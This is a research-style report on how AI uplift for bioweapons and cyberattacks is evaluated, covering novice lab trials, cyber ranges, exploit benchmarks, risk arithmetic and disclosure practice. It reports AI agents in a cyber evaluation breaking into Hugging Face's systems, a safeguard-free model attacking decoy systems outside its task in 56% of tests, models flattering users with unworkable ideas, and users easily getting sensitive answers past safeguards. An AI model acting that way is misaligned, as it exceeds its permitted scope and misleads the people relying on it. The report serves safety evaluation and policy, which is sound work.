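Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, blamed the models, saying in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive than people who used it less. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

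*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. It focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and a suitable method for joining them before doing any laboratory work. A model could in principle have done all of this planning.

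The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Since only 12 of them completed the task, the obvious conclusion was that most had failed at the hands-on stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. Their revised count was:

- 77 people were in the AI group.
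- 60 requested any materials.
- 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt.
- 29 of those also used a method that could have worked.
- 12 succeeded.

Among people with a workable plan, 12 out of 29 (41%) therefore succeeded, about twice the 21% (12 out of 56) in the original count. Many participants had failed before their laboratory skills mattered, often because a model had given them bad advice.

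If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the DNA task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan were likely more capable in general. Even if it were accurate, better advice on DNA could not have raised the main outcome much above 18%, because only about 14 people in the AI group produced the virus.

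Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the conversations, and that they cope better with badly written prompts. The researchers think a trial with these models could find more uplift. This is plausible. Torres has also noticed that newer models are less likely to invent convincing but incorrect DNA sequences. But nobody in the reanalysis tested the new advice in a laboratory. A novice might misunderstand it, fail to ask for it, or follow it correctly and still contaminate the sample. The reanalysis also has no new group of people working without AI. It is good evidence that one cause of failure has become less common, but it does not measure how many more people would now succeed.

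### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People now cite the trial in an older argument about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to pass on in writing. Some researchers consider it a serious barrier to biological weapons. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Experiments fail, and someone has to know what went wrong and what to change.

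People who need a model's help are also the least able to tell when its advice is bad, according to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has recorded the oral history of cold war weapons programmes. The conversations in the Active Site trial include an example. A model recommended the wrong piece of DNA, and many of the novices used it, though an expert would probably have noticed the mistake.

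Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" combines skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to run a protocol and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and only learning to diagnose new kinds of failure takes years. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but they think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

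As evidence that these skills are within reach, they note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. These examples are weaker evidence about people working alone, since most students have teachers, teammates and a laboratory where somebody has already solved the common problems. Amateurs who grow gene-edited bacteria at home are a closer comparison, but growing bacteria is much easier than making a weapon.

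Active Site's results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet group kept human cells alive through several generations. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be difficult for people without a mentor, because it requires clean technique and the ability to tell whether cells are healthy. The result shows that many novices can learn such skills from videos and practice, as Jia and colleagues would predict. But even with eight weeks of practice and unlimited attempts, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA task failed, and very few people in either group produced the virus.

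The remaining disagreement is mainly about what an attack requires. If the simplest route needs only basic skills, a determined novice might acquire them with a few months of practice, and good advice from a model could remove much of the remaining difficulty. If it needs someone who can diagnose unfamiliar failures, basic competence won't be enough. The published trials don't settle this, because all of them use harmless substitutes, and biosecurity experts have good reason not to publish a detailed account of the easiest route. Both sides can agree with NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what happens in a laboratory remains a significant constraint, but they disagree about how long it will last.

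### Novices working at a computer

AI makes a much larger difference when the task is to answer a question. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test and SecureBio's agentic tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had results from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. On the virology test, for example, the novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, while specialists averaged 22%.

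The study had two groups of participants. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. This makes good use of a small group because each person's results with AI can be compared with their own results without it, but the written results still depend on the habits of ten people. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single task.

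The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have been better than most novices at getting answers out of them. But the main comparison is between novices with and without AI, and even the lower end of the interval is a large effect.

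The models often scored higher alone than the people using them did, so some participants would have done better by submitting the model's answer. Hong and colleagues suspect a similar problem in the laboratory. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose it.

Differences between the two studies could explain why AI quadrupled accuracy on these problems but made no clear difference to Active Site's core tasks, even though the models came from about the same time. In the computer-based study, a person can succeed by copying a correct answer from the AI, whereas in a laboratory they must still carry out the work, and any of a dozen later mistakes can ruin it. The computer-based study also used many separate questions, which makes a difference much easier to detect than in a trial where only nine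 people in total succeeded.

Almost 90% of participants in the computer study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. Those were 2025 products, and developers have since added stricter filters, so the same participants would probably get far more refusals from the public versions of today's models.

### Smaller laboratory studies

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran an earlier and much smaller test of practical skill. They asked ten employees with no experience of this kind of work to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Some had only the internet, while others also had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The results favoured the AI group but were not statistically significant.

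With only ten people, the results could hardly have been statistically significant. Even if four out of five people had succeeded with AI and only one out of five without it, Fisher's exact test would have given P = 0.10, which is not significant. The study was useful mainly as a pilot. It showed that researchers could run such a comparison safely with complete beginners, and that wrong answers from a model could slow people down.

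The UK AI Security Institute has also studied how AI affects laboratory work. Hong and colleagues describe its published work, along with the Los Alamos study and an Anthropic pilot, as small, short or both. In December 2025, the institute reported that leading models could reliably write protocols for building viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. That finding is little evidence of how many novices could follow the protocols, and the institute's studies are too small to confirm or overturn Active Site's result.

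### Earlier trials of planning

In the first uplift trials, participants wrote plans or answered questions about how they would carry out a biological attack, and experts marked the results. The trials involved no laboratory work. In RAND's trial, published in January 2024, 36 people with varying expertise worked on such plans, and access to a language model made no significant difference to their scores. The average score was slightly lower with one of the two models and slightly higher with the other. Some participants struggled with refusals because they were using the public versions of the models.

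OpenAI published a larger trial of GPT-4 in the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts scored 0.88 points higher with AI and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the experts' apparently larger gain could easily be chance.

In Anthropic's 2025 trials, novices who used its models wrote noticeably better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than novices who used only the internet, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. According to Zhang and colleagues, the improvement was one reason the company adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants.

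These trials are now mostly of historical interest because they used GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones, and because a marker's opinion of a written plan is a poor guide to whether it would work. They established the basic comparison between AI and the internet, and their unimpressive results were one reason researchers began running trials in the laboratory.

### Experts and newer models

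No published trial has tested whether AI helps trained biologists do dangerous kinds of laboratory work. This is a serious gap, because developers' upper thresholds concern experts. Cassidy Nelson, a director at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might gain more from AI than novices do. They can ask better questions and are more likely to notice wrong answers.

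In a post for METR (2026), the AI evaluation non-profit where he worked, Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, explained why trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than students. Success is also harder to define, because an expert's most worrying project would be something new, whereas a novice can repeat a known procedure with a known result. Research also needs more oversight as it gets closer to a real threat.

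The nearest thing to such a trial is another planning exercise, which Anthropic ran in spring 2026. Biologists with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models worked faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than those who had only the internet. Those using Claude Mythos Preview earned about 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those without AI. But every protocol contained at least one critical error that would have caused a real experiment to fail. Anthropic's evaluators also found that the models were overconfident and tended to encourage users who proposed unworkable ideas.

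This is the only published uplift trial that used a 2026 model and bears directly on biological weapons, but nobody carried out the protocols in a laboratory. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up to its novice trial for later in 2026 but does not appear to have published any results. Therefore, no laboratory trial has measured uplift from any model that OpenAI or Anthropic now sells.

The main obstacle to these trials is time, not money. Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which are both written tests. But the trial also needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Since such trials take too long to run before every release, Righetti proposes running them about twice a year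 and using them to check whether the written tests predict what happens in a laboratory. Companies would still use the written tests for each release, and could tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial found it to be riskier than expected. This wouldn't work for models whose weights are public, because a developer can't recall them.

Running trials regularly would also be difficult. RAND researchers interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in biosecurity and other fields, including staff at Signature Science. The interviewees said that models change during a study, people get better at using them, and the baseline shifts as AI spreads into ordinary tools. Active Site had to add GPT-5 on the 28th day of its trial. In a few years, it may be hard to find novices who have never learned to work with AI, or to provide internet access without it.

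A repeat of the Active Site trial would also need more people. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected about 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% by 2030. If these forecasts are right, a trial with 76 people in each group would probably find no significant difference in either year.

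## Why biology is harder to test than cybersecurity

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts to take over a simulated company network, and the model succeeded three times. No biological test has shown a model carrying out a whole attack on a realistic target, partly because laboratory work is slow and expensive. A complete biological test would also be dangerous in itself.

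### Two cybersecurity tests

AISI's network is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which testers can follow an attack from start to finish. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, in three of ten attempts.

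Testers also learn from failed attempts, because AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones that show how far each attempt got (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). AISI began building ranges because its earlier tests were too artificial. It had adapted those tests from puzzles in public hacking competitions, which were simpler than real attacks and poorly represented defenders who watch for intruders (Ghanem, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, 2025).

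*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers one part of an attack in more detail, which is writing an exploit, a program that uses a known software flaw to take control of the software. It gave nine models three attempts at each of 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, with separate marks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. In the main version of the test, Mythos Preview took full control with 18 of the 41 flaws, and the other eight models, all publicly available, never did. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

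A tester can check whether an exploit works by running it against an untouched copy of the program. The exploit either makes the program do something forbidden or fails to, so nobody has to judge whether an attack plan looks plausible.

The tester does have to rule out cheating. For the top mark, ExploitBench's grading software generates a new random value for each round, and the exploit has to use that value in a way that only someone with full control could. The exploit must succeed in all three rounds, so a lucky guess or a remembered answer won't pass. Grading takes a few seconds at most.

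Cybersecurity test results carry over to the real world because the test can run an exact copy of the target program. If the version and settings match, an exploit that works on a sealed test machine should also work on somebody's laptop.

### Why there is no biological equivalent

A copy of a pathogen is also a real pathogen, so a team that tested every stage of making a biological weapon would end up with one. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told the Financial Times that biology can't be tested end to end because "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon" (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence*). Before joining RAND, she built up the US government's capacity to evaluate AI models for national-security risks, as she explained in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

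The law is another obstacle. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study how AI might help with weapons development, or who publish the results, risk accidentally violating national-security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. The risk is especially high for uplift studies, which is one reason they use harmless proxy tasks.

Even the tests that researchers can run are slow. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the same newspaper that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, but that detecting one in biology would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". For comparison, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another test with simulated networks, stops each task after two hours. The table compares the two kinds of test, using the Active Site trial of novices as the main laboratory example.

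| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object tested | Usually an AI agent working alone | A model's answers or designs, or a person working with a model |
| Setting | A copy of real software or a simulated network | Written questions, computer simulations, or a laboratory with harmless materials |
| How testers verify success | Run the attack and see whether it works | Use an answer key or a prediction, or make the product and measure it |
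| Time per attempt | Up to two hours in *AgentCyberRange* | Eight weeks in the Active Site trial |
| Cost per attempt | About $1 to $300 on ExploitBench | About $12,400 per participant in the Active Site trial |
| Repeats | 3 to 10 per task is common, and more are easy to add | Ten or more on some written tests, but one group of volunteers in a laboratory trial |
| Safety of the test | Safe if the test network is properly sealed | Safe with harmless substitutes, unsafe with the real thing |
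| Bearing on harm | Shows an attack working against a weakly defended target | Shows ability at some of the steps an attacker would need |

The biology cost is the trial's $1.9 million divided by its 153 participants.

Cybersecurity tests are cheaper to repeat than laboratory studies, so testers can more easily check whether a result is due to chance. With only ten attempts, the improvement from three successes to six could easily be chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. AISI could find out by running more attempts. In the laboratory, detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6% to 12% would take about 560 people and cost around $7 million at Active Site's cost per participant. On ExploitBench, 560 attempts by Mythos Preview would cost about $114,000, based on its average of $204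 per attempt in the main version of the test.

A single success also matters more in cybersecurity, because it shows that the model can do the task, and an attacker can run the model again cheaply. In one experiment on a real system, AISI found that a model could combine five steps to give an ordinary user access to other people's data. Finding that route cost less than £150 in computing.

SecureBio points out that a model can find a software flaw, write the exploit and use it entirely on computers, whereas in biology a person has to get materials and equipment and do the work by hand. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous biological ability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, meaning how much a model helps a person, with no obvious threshold. Cybersecurity has clearer thresholds, such as the first time a model completes a cyber range.

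### Working out the whole from its parts

Since nobody can test the whole path to a biological attack, evaluators test parts of it and try to infer the rest. The usual way to combine the parts is to multiply. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, imagines a project with seven steps, all of which have to succeed. If each has a 50% chance, the whole project has a chance of less than 1%. The next table adds some possible effects of AI:

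| Change | Calculation | Chance of finishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.5⁷ | 0.8% |
| AI raises one step to 90% | 0.9 × 0.5⁶ | 1.4% |
| AI raises every step to 60% | 0.6⁷ | 2.8% |
| AI raises every step to 90% | 0.9⁷ | 48% |

A little help with every step raises the chance of finishing more than a lot of help with one step. Even perfect help with a single step could only double that chance, because the step already works half the time. Olvera is sceptical for this reason. She thinks that AI helps substantially with finding information and sourcing, but that most of the later steps are physical and depend on experience with a particular organism.

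The conclusion changes if one step is much harder than the others. Suppose six steps each have a 90% chance of succeeding and the seventh has a 5% chance, which makes the overall chance 2.7%. Perfect help with the six easy steps would raise the overall chance to only 5%. Help that raised the hard step from 5% to 50% would raise the overall chance to 27%.

### Independence

The calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, which is unlikely to be true of people. Suppose half of those who try are competent and have a 90% chance of success at each of the seven steps, while the other half have a 10% chance. Testers who examined each step separately, with a fresh sample of people, would find a 50% success rate every time. Multiplying those rates gives 0.8%, but the share of people who would finish the whole project is (0.9⁷ + 0.1⁷) ÷ 2, or about 24%. This is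 about 30 times higher because the people who succeed at one step are mostly the same people who succeed at the others.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by defining the chance at each step as the chance that a particular type of attacker who has passed the earlier steps will also pass this one. Multiplying these conditional chances gives the correct chance of passing every step. In the example, they are 50% at the first step, 82% at the second and about 90% at each step after that.

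Conditional rates are hard to measure. ExploitBench can measure them because each attempt continues from one stage to the next. Of the 41 flaws, Mythos Preview triggered 37, gained limited control with 35, gained wider control with 21 and took full control with 18. The conditional rates are therefore 90%, 95%, 60% and 86%, which multiply to 44%, or 18 out of 41. The third stage was the hardest, since it had the lowest rate.

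Most biological tests start afresh, so a model's score on one doesn't show how well it would do after completing the previous stage. Liu and colleagues recommend designing tests that chain together, such as a written test of planning followed by agentic tests of ordering materials and programming a laboratory robot. This would cover more stages, but the results would give the chance of success at each stage given success at the previous one only if each test used the model's output from the test before, including any mistakes.

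### Retries, alternative routes and helpers

The basic calculation also assumes the attacker gets only one try. If the attacker could try each step up to three times, with an independent 50% chance each time, the chance of passing a step would rise to 87.5% and the chance of finishing to 39%. If the attacker discovered failures only at the end and had to restart the whole project, three tries would give a 2.3% chance of finishing. Retries help most when the attacker can tell immediately that a step has failed.

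Olvera argues that recognising failures is what makes biology difficult. Checking a sample takes time and can contaminate it, materials spoil, and a person who skips the check may not discover the problem until three steps later. Retrying also doesn't help if the person keeps making the same mistake. Few of Active Site's volunteers completed the core tasks, even with unlimited attempts. But a model that was good at recognising failures could make every retry more useful, so its effect would not be limited to one step.

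An attacker can complete some steps in more than one way. The six-stage model in Anterola et al. has alternative routes at two of the stages. If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75%, so an analyst who counts only one route will underestimate the danger.

Skilled helpers raise the chance of success at the steps they know. A specialist who raised three of the seven steps from 50% to 90% would increase the chance of finishing from 0.8% to 4.6%, and might also notice failures early enough for retries to work. But each extra person might also reveal the plan. A model's effect therefore depends on who is using it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises a RAND report, notes that a lack of information or materials might stop individuals with few resources, while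 well-resourced groups could get past such barriers.

### Why both sides use the same calculation

Sceptics emphasise that the chance of completing an attack remains low. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They found no good evidence that the language models of the time increased the risk, and observed that an attack needs more than information. They wanted researchers to study everything an attack requires, including materials, skills and facilities, and not just the information a model can provide.

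Worried experts can point out that a rise from 0.8% to 2.8% more than triples each group's chance of success, and that the overall risk also grows with the number of groups that try. If 100 groups tried, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 55% at 0.8% each and 94% at 2.8% each. Very few groups have ever seriously tried, so 100 is probably far too many, but one success might be enough to cause a pandemic.

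Both sides' arithmetic is correct, but their inputs are guesses. The number of steps is also partly a choice. An analyst who split each of Olvera's seven steps in two and carelessly gave all 14 a 50% chance would get 0.006% without learning anything new about the attack. The calculation helps identify which steps matter most, but it's weak evidence about how likely an attack is.

Anterola and colleagues suggest a more disciplined way to make these guesses. Experts would estimate how much AI improves an attacker's odds at each stage and how uncertain they are. A computer would then combine the estimates thousands of times, drawing different values from each expert's range. A model might cross a threshold if it doubled the chance of a successful attack in at least a tenth of these combinations. The improvement would also have to come from the stages that currently hold attackers back. They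 can't apply the rule yet because nobody has produced suitable estimates for those stages.

### Where cybersecurity tests fall short

Cybersecurity tests saturate too. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's set of single challenges on every attempt, though AISI estimates that each would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI limits how much computing models can use on these tasks, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to measure a trend.

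Contamination is another shared problem. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might partly reflect its training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. Cybersecurity has an advantage over biology here because the steady supply of newly disclosed flaws makes a contaminated test fairly easy to replace.

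Simulated networks are also easier to attack than many real ones. AISI's ranges start with the attacker inside the network, have no active defenders, and don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Anterola and colleagues overstate what the 32-step range shows when they say that it covers the full chain of an attack and directly measures the chance of success. Elsewhere in the paper, they more accurately call it a proxy.

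In cybersecurity, too, a model can succeed at parts of a task but fail at the whole. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles but finished the range in only three of its first ten attempts. The security company Irregular reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to combine them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, though tests that miss these failures seem more likely to overestimate it.

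Cyber tests can also be unsafe if the barrier around them fails. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to check whether models would attack decoy systems around the test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

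### How much biology testers can do quickly

A good deal of biology is already digital. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites researchers who warn that current AI models can design viral genomes and forecast how pathogens evolve. Evaluators can test some of this work without a laboratory. Liu and colleagues prefer tests that a program can score, then tests that another AI model can score reliably, with human experts as the last resort. A program can score ABC-Bench, so running it on a new model is much like running a cyber test.

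Some digital tests in biology give results nearly as direct as a working exploit. For example, a tester can run a screening program to see whether it flags a DNA order. But the result doesn't show whether the DNA would do anything in a living cell.

Researchers could test how well computer-based scores predict success in a laboratory by asking people to take a project with a harmless organism from the first plan to the finished product, using the result of each stage in the next. This trial would be longer than Active Site's, which kept its tasks separate. It would be biology's closest equivalent to AISI's range, but it would take months and, like the range, would leave out some of what makes a real attack difficult.

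New laboratories might make such trials more common. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of its two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, and work toward that aim could include paying for long laboratory trials.

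### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Biology and cybersecurity tests differ in degree in their time, cost and number of repeats. Larger budgets and laboratory robots could reduce all three differences, although living cells will still need days to grow. Saturation, contamination and unrealistic settings affect tests in both fields.

Anterola and colleagues argue that the historical records of biology and cybersecurity differ in "kind, not degree". They calculate risk as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm that a success would cause. Cybersecurity has data on all three. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to count. The closest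 thing to current data may be what developers notice on their own systems. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons development between December and August, though Anthropic noted that intent is hard to determine.

Anterola and colleagues are right about biology, but they overstate the contrast with cybersecurity because their cyber figures are also rough. The $500 billion estimate has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose many of the other inputs themselves. Still, researchers can improve the cyber figures by collecting more data, whereas only real attacks could provide the equivalent data for biology. This difference exists more because biological attacks have been rare than because of anything in biology itself.

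A cyber tester can run a whole attack harmlessly on a sealed-off machine that the tester owns, but biology has no equivalent test because a dangerous pathogen can infect the tester. Experiments with harmless organisms can show whether a model helps people plan, assemble and troubleshoot, but someone still has to judge how much of that help would carry over to a dangerous organism. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, relevant data is often classified, especially data on states' use of AI, so outside researchers may have to make that judgement without some of the best evidence.

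## What can be published about biological tests

A cybersecurity tester who finds a dangerous flaw can usually publish the details after users have installed a fix. The tester first reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainer, who writes the fix. This procedure, called coordinated disclosure, rarely works in biology, so readers of biological test results often get only a score or a short verdict and have to take the rest on trust.

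### Why the cyber procedure seldom carries over

OpenAI started this procedure for the two unreported software flaws that GPT-6 Astra found during testing, and announced on 1 September 2026 that it was "in the process of disclosing" both to the maintainers. It said how many flaws there were and that Astra had used them as part of a longer attack, but gave no technical description. It was equally brief about flaws Astra had found in a well-protected browser and operating system, and named neither product, so outsiders learned roughly what the model could do but not how to do it themselves.

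Coordinated disclosure works because somebody is responsible for the software, can often write a fix within weeks, and can distribute it online. Once most users have updated, the details of the flaw are much less useful to an attacker, although machines without the update remain exposed.

Suppose instead that a test shows a model helping someone past a difficult step in making a pathogen. There is no quick equivalent of a software update for the human immune system. A vaccine or treatment takes months at best and often years to develop, and then has to reach people. The pathogen's biology doesn't change in the meantime, so a detailed account of the model's success could be as useful to an attacker in five years as on the day it was published.

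Some biological defences are software that developers can patch. SecureBio handled the screening-evasion problem in GPT-6.2 Astra as cybersecurity testers handle a software flaw, publishing its results from before and after OpenAI's fix. But the fix protected only OpenAI's model. Anyone who knew the exact requests in the test could try them on another company's model or one with public weights, which is a good reason to publish refusal rates and keep the requests private.

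### The threat-ideation exercise for GPT-6.2

Turner quotes system card passages describing OpenAI's most secretive published test. The company invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive, unpublished information about existing and new biological threats out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its guardrails removed. Their prompts were short and open-ended, to imitate someone without specialised knowledge looking for a dangerous idea to pursue.

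The experts worked in a secure environment, and nobody shared details outside the testing group. OpenAI said that publishing specific findings could create a safety risk by "drawing attention to harmful biological insights". It published only an overall verdict from the experts' internal report, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The experts added that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats.

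The secrecy is easy to defend when a test searches for dangerous ideas, because the ideas are the result and readers can't unlearn them once they are published. In a test of laboratory troubleshooting, by contrast, the evaluator can publish the score and keep the questions private.

The verdict still tells a reader something. The removal of the guardrails makes refusals an unlikely explanation for the poor result, and the people judging the ideas were qualified to do so. But it leaves out a good deal:

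- The experts were also looking for unpublished information about existing threats. The verdict covers only the model's ability to come up with new ones, so a reader can't tell how the other half of the exercise went.
- "Weakness" has no stated comparison. The model might be weak beside a pandemic expert and still have better ideas than the novice whom the experts were imitating.
- OpenAI did not say how many prompts the experts tried or how long they spent.

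The number of prompts limits how small a risk a test can rule out. Suppose, for illustration, that the experts got no dangerous ideas in 20 independent attempts. The true rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). With none in 300 attempts, the limit would be about 1%. Even at 1%, a person who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous idea (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An expert might recognise it among the other answers where a novice might not.

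OpenAI could have published the number of prompts, the hours spent and whether the two experts agreed, none of which would help an attacker. It also chose which sentences of the internal report to release. Even if the company is honest, published verdicts will tend to be reassuring, because those are safe to publish, while announcing that the model had produced an excellent idea for causing a pandemic would attract people who want to misuse it. OpenAI could reduce this bias by promising in advance to publish a grade on a fixed scale, whatever the result, or by asking a government institute to read the full report and confirm that the summary is fair. It described the exercise as a pilot, so it may still do either.

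SecureBio was more open about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. It described the kinds of task it set, such as programming a laboratory robot or designing proteins with specialised AI tools, and compared the model's scores with those of experts with doctorates. On three of four knowledge tests, the model scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested. These details don't reveal any questions or answers. Reporting results this way is easier when a test has an answer key. SecureBio's scientists also questioned a version of the model without guardrails by hand, and those results are harder to express as a number.

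### A biological flaw with a fix

A study led by Microsoft shows that coordinated disclosure can work in biology when there is something to patch. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Science*, the researchers reported that screening software at DNA suppliers could not reliably detect harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They worked with four suppliers to test the software and improve it. The disclosure took two years:

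- In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann took a first paper to a workshop. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them there that they probably didn't want to distribute it, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.
- By Wittmann's account, the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two of the discovery. The team then tested a much wider range of proteins and improved the software further.
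- In about July 2024, the team told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 member companies and organisations, about the flaw and where to get the updated software.
- In December 2024, the team posted a preliminary version of the paper that left out many details.
- In October 2025, *Science* published the final version, some 15 months after the notice to suppliers.

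The team borrowed its procedure from the emergency response teams that handle new software flaws. Deciding whom to tell was harder than it would have been for a software flaw with a single maintainer. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that the team considered anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours close enough to the problem to be told, since secrecy would have gained nothing against such a person.

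The team spent most of the two years deciding what to publish. Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), said on Microsoft Research's podcast that some people had advised them that nobody should ever share such information because the consequences could be catastrophic, while others had said that nobody could build defences without it. The team decided on each piece of data separately, by asking how much it would help an attacker who could already use the same open-source tools. This allowed them to restore a lot of information that the preliminary version had left out. Alexanian said that specialists found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity because it included data.

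The journal's reviewers then asked for some of the details the team was still withholding. The team arranged for IBBIS to control access to them instead of publishing them or refusing the request. The material has three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening caught, and the software. Applicants need a recognised institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the data. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and lets them dispute the decision. This kind of check is more reliable at keeping out strangers than dishonest insiders, and nobody can take back a file that an approved user leaks.

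In cybersecurity, the details of a flaw usually become public after it is fixed. Here the team wants the controls to be permanent, with good reason. The patch greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work, but it didn't catch everything, and suppliers outside the consortium may not have installed it. The design tools have also advanced. James Diggans, who chairs the consortium and works for the supplier Twist Bioscience, pointed out that the tools in the study were already two years old when it was published, and wanted someone to repeat the work every six months.

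The study had an advantage over OpenAI's ideation exercise because a few identifiable organisations ran the faulty software and could fix it. If the exercise's two pandemic experts had found a dangerous new idea, they would have had nobody comparable to report it to.

### Reasons for silence

An evaluator who withholds something may have any of several reasons, which cover different material and expire at different times.

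| Reason | What it mainly covers | When it stops applying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information hazard | Dangerous ideas, methods and ways around safeguards | When a defence exists, or never |
| Keeping questions out of training data | Questions and answer keys | When evaluators retire the test |
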